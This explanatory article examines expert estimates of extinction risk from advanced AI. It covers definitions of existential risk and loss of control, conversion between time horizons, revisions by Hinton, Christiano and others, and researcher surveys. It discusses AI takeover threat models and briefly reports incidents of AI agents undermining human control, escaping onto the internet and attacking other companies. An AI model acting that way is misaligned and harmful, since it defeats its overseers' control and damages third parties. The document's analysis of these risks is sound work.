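# Expert estimates of extinction risk from advanced AI and the case for government intervention

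## What an estimate of AI extinction risk says

Since 2023, many prominent AI researchers have publicly estimated the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently leave humans without a say in their future. Their estimates range from far below 1% to above 99%. Researchers with higher estimates usually argue that people may not be able to control machines more capable than themselves. Many of them also conclude that companies racing one another for profit will not manage the danger unless governments force them to.

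The probability that AI will cause extinction, the explanation of how it could, and the call for government intervention are separate claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may still want strict regulation, because 2% is a high risk when everyone's life is at stake, while others may put it at 50% and think governments would only make matters worse. The explanation could also be right even if nobody can derive a reliable probability from it.

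Estimates of extinction risk and calls for government intervention tend to appear together in public debate, as they did in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed the post. He put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on building such systems and was calling senators to a briefing.

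### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) divides it into four classes, the first of which is extinction. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is possible. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

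This definition depends mainly on permanence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as examples. So a disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and still not be existential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Extinction therefore counts as a catastrophe only if it happens early.

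The remaining terms describe the chain of events that worries most of the researchers in question. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its models might become good enough at AI research to produce more capable models, which then do further research. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it might lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Whether that goes well depends on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If alignment fails, the result could be an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain decisive power and humans cannot take it back.

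A takeover is also called permanent loss of control. The word "permanent" matters because people also use "loss of control" for much smaller events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research group Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no agreement. In the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, the term implies that there is no clear way to regain control, while in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI it can include losses from which people recover. They propose grading events by severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, though this may take enormous resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as extinction. They excluded human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. That is understandable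 but awkward, since a world where AI rules and people survive is a large part of what many researchers fear.

### A forum comment and a one-sentence statement

A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called p(doom), after the mathematical notation for probability. The term's earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The commenter, a sceptic writing about prophecies of doom in general, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). One suggested answer was that frightening people is good marketing.

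For years "p(doom)" remained something of an in-joke. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn of AI's dangers. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained it to readers as the tech world's new slang. A month later, Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) urged people worried about AI to stop using the term. One of King's complaints was that people had come to use a high number to show that they belonged to the group. Casual figures call for some care, because a number quoted to show which side someone is on carries little information about the risk.

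The *Statement on AI Risk*, the other landmark of 2023, contains no number. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. So did the chief executives of three frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

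The organisers kept the text short to make it easier to voice such a concern and to make it common knowledge how many experts shared it. As a result, the sentence contains no probability or time period, no account of how extinction would come about, and no indication of who should act. Someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it, and so could someone who thought it was 90%. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, made the political appeal separately in the press release, where he called on the industry and governments to confront the risk with the kind of effort that nations had put into avoiding nuclear war. The signatures are good evidence that leading scientists and executives took extinction seriously as a possibility, but not of how likely any of them thought it was.

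### Making two estimates comparable

None of these estimates is a measured frequency, because there are no past superintelligences to count. Bostrom treats the probability of an existential risk as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the present evidence. A cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion inside, even if it turns out to be empty. In September 2026, much of the public understood the estimates differently. Axios compared the effect to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, whereas inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Such uncertainty is still a reason for caution, just as not knowing whether there is a lion in the cave is a reason to stay out.

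Identical figures can also describe different beliefs. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied total existential risk for the century typically put it at 10–20%, and press reports attribute the same range to Hinton. But the range Bostrom reported covers all four of his classes of existential risk and every source of danger, including engineered diseases, while Hinton's covers only extinction from AI. To compare two estimates, readers need to know the outcome, the horizon (the period the estimate covers), any condition it assumes, and whether the person giving it has already adjusted it towards other people's opinions.

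Differences in which outcome an estimate covers probably cause the most confusion. "Doom" may or may not include people using AI to make biological weapons, or a takeover that leaves everyone alive. One reader of King's essay illustrated the problem with two invented debaters, Alice, who gives 90%, and Bob, who gives 5%. Both think humans will very likely lose power for good, and neither much expects AI to kill everyone. They sound like opponents because only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. The same confusion affects real estimates. A headline in TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view in 2023 as a 50% chance of doom. Christiano's own estimate was about 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and near 50% for any irreversible ruin of humanity's future.

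Differences in time horizon look easier to handle, because a formula converts between them. Let h be the chance of catastrophe in any one year, given that it has not happened yet, and suppose that h never changes. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − h)^n, so the risk over n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. A risk of 10% over thirty years comes to about 0.35% a year, and 10% over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year, three times as much.

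| Estimate as stated | Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% over 30 years | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.11% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 10% |

If an estimate has no end date, any constant risk approaches certainty over time. This is a problem for open-ended uses of p(doom). King mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

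Assuming a constant yearly risk works fairly well for asteroids but poorly for dangers that arrive with a particular technology. Bostrom argues that most of the biggest existential risks are of the second kind. The yearly risk from superintelligence is zero while no such system exists, jumps when someone builds one, and may drop again if people come through the transition safely.

A hypothetical researcher might see a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next ten years and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, which makes the risk 10% for the decade. The table would convert that to 65% for the century. But if the danger comes only when superintelligence arrives, and it is certain to arrive by the end of the century, the researcher's figure for the century is 20%. The conversion can also mislead in the other direction. If someone who expects superintelligence within five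 years puts the risk at 10% this century, their figure for this decade may be nearly 10%, not 1%. The formula is useful for noticing that two figures cover different periods, but it can't show what the researcher would have estimated for the other period.

The 20% in that example is a conditional estimate, meaning that it assumes something else happens first. In September 2026 Christiano wrote of expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and added that most people could die if that happened. Neither remark includes the probability of its condition. Two people can agree that a superintelligence would have an 80% chance of causing catastrophe and still report overall risks of 72% and 4% for the same period, because one puts the chance of anyone building it at 90% and the other at 5%. They disagree about the pace of technology, so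 arguing about the difficulty of alignment would not resolve their disagreement.

The unstated condition that matters most for policy is how hard people will try to prevent the disaster. Some estimates assume no further effort, so they are warnings about what happens if nobody acts. A forecast that includes the laws and precautions its author expects may be low precisely because the author expects governments to step in, and citing it as a reason for governments to stay out would be circular.

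An estimate of extinction risk may or may not take other people's opinions into account. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you set aside the bare fact that other people disagree. It can draw on their reasons, as far as you know them, but it doesn't shift towards their views merely because they are clever or numerous. An all-things-considered estimate can shift for those reasons too. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, the distinction goes back to 2008, when a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias lamented that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. The line is not always sharp. Soon afterwards, the economist Robin Hanson wondered which side of it a half-remembered encyclopedia article would fall on.

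Aird bases decisions on the all-things-considered figure but thinks people should feel free to report their impression too, and should make clear which one they are giving. Otherwise, readers may treat the figures as independent evidence and count some of it twice. Suppose two researchers start at 2% and 50%, learn of each other's views, and each move halfway to the average of 26%. They now report 14% and 38%. Their disagreement has halved, though neither has learned anything new about AI. Few people who publish estimates specify which kind they are giving, but Hinton has given both, more than 50% by his own reasoning and 10–20% after taking account of what others think.

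## How individual researchers' estimates have changed

Most of the well-known estimates of AI risk have risen since 2023, though often by less than the headlines suggest. Researchers sometimes give a new number because of new evidence, and sometimes because they are answering a different question, such as the risk of takeover instead of extinction, or the risk over the next ten years instead of the next thirty. Online lists that show one number per person don't distinguish between these cases. Hinton and Christiano have explained their figures often enough for readers to tell whether they changed their minds or answered a different question.

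### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton's biggest change of mind came before he gave any numerical estimates. In Toronto in November 2026, he admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He had also thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away. By May 2023, when he left Google and began to warn the public, he had given up both beliefs.

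His early figure was about 10%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the version he would give to governments: "a 10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". In the first half of 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, he put the risk at more than 50% as an independent impression and 10–20% all things considered. Bensinger and colleagues date the session to April. Lists that date it to 27 June seem to use the day METR posted the recording.

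Hinton gave the 10% figure as advice for governments, which suggests that he had already allowed for what others thought. It should therefore be compared with the 10–20% rather than the figure of over 50%. His private estimate may have been much higher the whole time.

In December 2024, the month Geoffrey Hinton collected his Nobel prize in physics, newspapers reported that his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI had risen. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* compared his 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years with his earlier 10%, and reported his warning that AI was changing "much faster" than expected. But when the BBC's Today programme asked whether he had changed his one-in-ten estimate, Hinton reportedly answered "Not really" and then gave the 10–20% range.

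His answer is more consistent with the earlier figures than the headline is. He had already given METR an estimate of 10–20% that year. The estimates also cover different periods. If the risk is spread evenly, 10–20% over thirty years is about 7–14% over twenty, a range that includes the 10% he suggested for governments. The change by December was in his view of how fast AI was progressing.

In an April 2025 interview with CBS, Hinton again gave 10–20%, but this time as the chance of AI taking over, which people might survive. He did not present this as a revision, and probably did not mean it as one.

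Hinton gave the next figure on 9 September 2026 in a BBC Newsnight interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone was not an unreasonable estimate and that 1% was a silly one, but that nobody knows how to calculate such a number. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

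Hinton's estimate has moved from 10–20% within thirty years to 10% within about ten. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, it has risen from between 0.35% and 0.74% a year to about 1%, which is roughly 1.4 to 3 times the earlier rate. But the danger Hinton describes would arrive with a particular technology, so he may think the same total risk will simply come sooner. This reading seems closer to what he said, since he described a shorter window and gave no sign that the probability had grown.

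Hinton's all-things-considered estimate oddly stayed near 10%. It should have risen as the people whose views he takes into account became more worried, and many of them had. He may have been endorsing a number that was already in the news. The interview followed an Anthropic researcher's claim that the risk of extinction within ten years was above 10%, so Hinton's 10% is not an independent estimate of the same thing.

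He has been in the news since then but has not given a new estimate. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) covers his warnings around a briefing for US senators on 16 September. In October he answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, as *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. In Toronto in November, he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

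### Paul Christiano

Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and once led alignment research at OpenAI. In April 2023 he gave a few figures on a podcast. After people misinterpreted them, he published a fuller set with three main totals.

| Outcome | How the total adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% by AI that humans build, plus 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later | 22% |
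| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% for other reasons | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 22% takeover, plus 9% mass death without a takeover, plus 15% other lasting damage | 46% |

"Powerful" meant able to make human labour obsolete, and "most" meant more than half. The 15% in the last row covers cases in which people use the new technology to ruin their own prospects, for example by creating a permanent dystopia, but AI neither takes over nor kills most people.

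Christiano's three totals cover overlapping outcomes, so they should not be added together. He estimated that most people would die in about half of AI takeovers. Mass death accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points he gave to ruined futures of all kinds, or 43%. Someone with a much lower total could still attribute a larger share of it to death. In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the chance of doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which means extinction by 2050 makes up at least about three-quarters of his total.

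Reporters could therefore choose between two accurate figures. The Independent used the broader one in its headline on 3 May 2023, "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Other outlets led with "10 to 20%", his podcast estimate of the chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. A reader who saw both headlines might think that he had changed his mind within days or that one outlet had misreported him.

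Christiano also told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. The odds at 66% are about four times the odds at 33%, so any later change smaller than that could be noise.

The estimates also assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. In the discussion under the post, one reader put the chance of things going badly above 95% if governance failed or did not exist. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, and 15% with realistic efforts. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, since companies have commercial reasons to fix a product that disobeys its users. But he thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement. He said he had very little idea how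 serious a problem takeover would be, and had not yet seen a convincing argument that it would happen by default.

In September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, he gave new estimates for the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He again called them all-things-considered estimates. They imply that the annual risk rises from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in each of the next two.

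The 15% figures from 2023 and 2026 measure different things. In 2023 Christiano was estimating the chance that AI built by humans would take over, whenever it was built. By 2026 he was putting the same probability on a takeover in the three years to autumn 2029. To reach 15% that quickly without changing his earlier views about takeover, he would have to think that most of the danger lay in those three years. Even counting the full 22%, about two-thirds would have to fall before the end of 2029.

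Christiano explained why his estimate of the timing had changed so much. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years, and that progress might then become extremely fast. He also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had undermined human control as public evidence that a theoretical worry had become a practical one.

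He may also have become more pessimistic about the problem itself. In 2023 he put the risk at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. In 2026 he wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment. That seems to imply a probability above 50%, even with some effort at prevention, but the two conditions differ, so this is only weak evidence.

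### Christiano's November warnings

Two months later Christiano's estimates seemed to rise sharply. He opened the first of his Toronto lectures on 9 November by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He said the odds were "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

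A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), Christiano put the chance of takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought it was well above 10% if developers pushed ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

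Christiano's estimates of 15% and, three years later, 50% are for nearly the same outcome, but they rest on different assumptions. The 50% assumes development at full speed, while the 15% also took account of the chance that companies or governments would slow it down. His view of the risk may therefore have changed by less than the difference between the two estimates. He told an audience in Toronto that he hoped the true risk was below 50% because he hoped governments would slow development.

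Still, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless Christiano's estimate actually rose. Suppose the three-year risk is 50% at full speed and 5% with an effective slowdown. For the overall risk to be 15%, the chance of proceeding at full speed would have to be only about 22%. If full speed and a slowdown were equally likely, the overall risk would be 27.5%. Christiano also said the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments acted, which suggests he doesn't think a slowdown would mostly solve the problem.

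The one-year figure is weaker evidence of a change. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reduces "more like 10% than 1%" to a single number, as a headline more or less has to, but the phrase covers a range. Small risks are most naturally compared by ratio, which puts the midpoint between 1% and 10% at about 3%, so September's 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%. Even a move from 4% to 10% multiplies the odds by less than three, which is smaller than the day-to-day variation he had described in 2023.

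His stated reasons are better evidence that he changed his mind. He told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become a pretty severe one, even over the next 6 to 12 months. According to Constantin, he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR about Anthropic.

The METR finding was probably its estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This bears directly on Christiano's main short-term worry, that AI companies are automating their own research and could therefore speed up suddenly.

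The same finding changed other forecasts. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down much. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In April 2025, he had put p(doom) at 70–80%. An earlier arrival date leaves less time to reduce that risk, though it does not by itself raise the estimate.

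Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had a p(doom) of 70% in September 2025. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the sudden shift to shorter forecasts was in the right direction, but that many people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50%.

Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016. That seems mostly right. Between 2023 and November 2026, Christiano mainly changed how soon he expected the danger and how much of it he expected in the next few years.

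The press sometimes left out the conditions Christiano attached to his estimates. The subheading on Wells's article reads "AI will probably kill most of us", which goes further than the remarks Wells quotes from the first night. Christiano said that a takeover was a coin flip if development continued at full speed, and that a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true even if each of them would probably die of something else.

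### Other estimates that rose

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have lowered the estimate by at least a fifth for other reasons.

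Bengio showed some of the inputs to his 20% estimate, so readers can see how changing one would affect it. If human-level AI by 2033 were certain and the other inputs stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 40%. Bengio has not published that revision. In an October 2025 interview with The Wall Street Journal, he instead argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made one of the largest recorded changes. His p(doom) rose from about 20% in 2021 to over 80% by December 2023. His odds therefore went from four to one against to more than four to one in favour, a factor of about sixteen. Evidence alone would justify that change only if it were about sixteen times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that was not. Those two years brought ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an open race between companies. It is hard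 to say whether these developments amount to that much evidence, particularly because the figures have no stated outcome or time horizon.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given two estimates, but for different questions. In March 2023, he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%. In October 2026, he gave a range of 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom, for "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI playing some causal role. That could include a nuclear war in which AI had a part. Aaronson may well be more worried than he was, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

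Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate probably did not rise between 2023 and 2025, though it appears to have. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. In September 2025 Axios quoted him giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That figure is the top of his earlier range, and the outcome it refers to is at least as vague and need not mean extinction.

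An unusually clear estimate from September 2026 put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but sources disagree about who made it. 凤凰网 attributes it to Jacob Coxon, while one list of p(doom) figures, citing CNBC, attributes it to Evan Hubinger. A reader who found both could easily mistake them for separate estimates.

The following month Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 50% as an expression of his own uncertainty. He assumed that someone creates superintelligence but did not specify when. Christiano's similar estimate differs because it includes the chance that superintelligence does not arrive within three years.

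### Estimates that fell or hardly moved

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, has by contrast lowered his estimate. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026) gives his p(doom) as "down to 5%". He had worked on mathematically verified safeguards for AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. He still thinks verification is essential, but now puts more hope in aligned AI systems that can recognise shared ideas of what is good and band together against dangerous ones.

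Dalrymple no longer considers global coordination on safe AI plausible, so his lower estimate of 5% does not reflect greater faith in governments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long given one of the highest estimates, at over 95%. His considered position is conditional. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, wrote that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They would have been only moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but they did not rule out its arrival within a year or two. They also thought a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

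By September 2026, a year after publishing his book with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky had a long list of new evidence to discuss. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how AI agents escaped onto the internet and attacked other companies that summer. People who already expected disaster saw such events as confirmation, but their risk estimates had little room to rise.

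Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is at the other end of the range. Press coverage in April 2024 put his estimate below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Near 0% or 100%, a large change in the odds can look small as a percentage. If LeCun went from 0.01% to 1%, the odds would rise about a hundredfold, far more than Hendrycks's did, but the change would hardly show on a chart of p(doom). Similarly, a rise from 95% to 99.9% would multiply the odds by more than fifty.

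Some entries on the lists were not estimates of this kind. The lists usually give 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In August 2022, considering a scenario in which transformative AI arrived very soon, he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was limiting how confident he thought others should be. The lists sometimes give "above 0%" for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Altman had called the risk big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis had said it was worth researching very carefully.

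### The estimates by date

The dates listed for estimates can be as misleading as the estimates themselves. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%. One widely used list gives his estimate as 5–50% and dates it May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the source. Legg gave the estimate before ChatGPT existed and before Google bought DeepMind, so it can't be used to judge how he reacted to either.

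The table gives the date when each person spoke or wrote, or the date of the earliest report if that is uncertain. "Not stated" means the figure came without a time horizon or definition, and "none" means the person attached no special condition.

| Person | Date said | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Extinction | About a year after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists | 5–50% |
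| Hendrycks | 2021 | Doom, undefined | Not stated | None | About 20% |
| Hinton | 2023 | Catastrophe or extinction | Varies; 20 years in one version | None | About 10% |
| Aaronson | March 2023 | Extinction with the AI race as a central cause | Not stated | None | About 2% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | None | 22% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | None | 20% |
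| Christiano | April 2023 | Future irreversibly damaged | 10 years after powerful AI | None | 46% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | Not stated | No effort to prevent it | About 50% |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Catastrophe, including misuse by people | A decade for human-level AI | None | About 20% |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated | None | 10–25% |
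| Hendrycks | By December 2023 | Doom, undefined | Not stated | None | Over 80% |
| LeCun | By April 2024 | Extinction | Not stated | None | Below 0.01% |
| Hinton | April or June 2024 | Existential threat | Not stated | None; independent impression | Over 50% |
| Hinton | April or June 2024 | Existential threat | Not stated | None; all-things-considered | 10–20% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | None | 10–20% |
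| Hinton | April 2025 | AI takeover | Not stated | None | 10–20% |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI colleagues | August 2025 | Extinction | Not stated | Superintelligence built with roughly current methods | "Expected outcome" |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None | 25% |
| Dalrymple | July 2026 | Doom, undefined | Not stated | None | 5% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
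| Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | About 10 years | None | About 10% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Irving | October 2026 | Doom, undefined | Not stated | Superintelligence exists | 50% |
| Aaronson | October 2026 | Humans doom themselves, with AI as one cause | Not stated | None | 5–50% |
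| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |

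## Surveys, forecasts and whether the numbers can guide policy

Lists of estimates by famous people favour those whose opinions make news. Surveys and forecasting tournaments put the same question to many less famous people at about the same time, which removes much of the confusion over definitions and dates. The typical answer from AI researchers is lower than Hinton's or Christiano's, though still high for a risk of extinction. But group estimates have their own problems, mainly that the results depend on who chooses to answer and how the questions are worded.

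### Thousands of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to four questions about the worst outcomes. The survey was designed to give each participant the last question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random. "Disempowerment" here means a loss of power as permanent and severe as extinction.

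| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if AI comes to outdo workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

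The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If three people answer 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 22%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either "one in twenty" or "one in six" from the first row. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean allows for the chance that the alarmed minority is right, which is arguably what a government should care about.

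The second row contains a logical error. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But people who got the loss-of-control question gave higher answers, as in 2022. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the difference probably comes from the wording, because naming a specific cause seems to make a disaster easier to believe in.

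The fourth question may instead have lowered estimates. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean was the lowest of the four questions.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. This gap is hard to explain, since an occupation seems to be no more than the tasks it consists of.

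The largest wording effect comes from a different survey, of college graduates. Those who were first shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked to give the risk from AI as "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) wondered whether experts' estimates might fall in the same way.

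AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives some reasons for doubt. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chances to compare AI with lightning, gave similar or slightly higher figures. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers, so the question is still open.

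Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. Several details make a large bias less likely. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was also 5%.

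That last result is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also makes the survey weaker evidence of the danger's size. If researchers who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% can't depend much on careful study. It is better evidence that ordinary AI researchers don't dismiss the danger.

Other surveys of researchers have produced different results. In the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list a 2019 survey in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its *FAQ*, so the best survey of the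 field predates most of the events that alarmed Christiano.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It gave 169 participants months to think and argue, whereas a survey takes people's first answers. Eighty-nine of the participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

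On AI the two groups ended far apart. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives their median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

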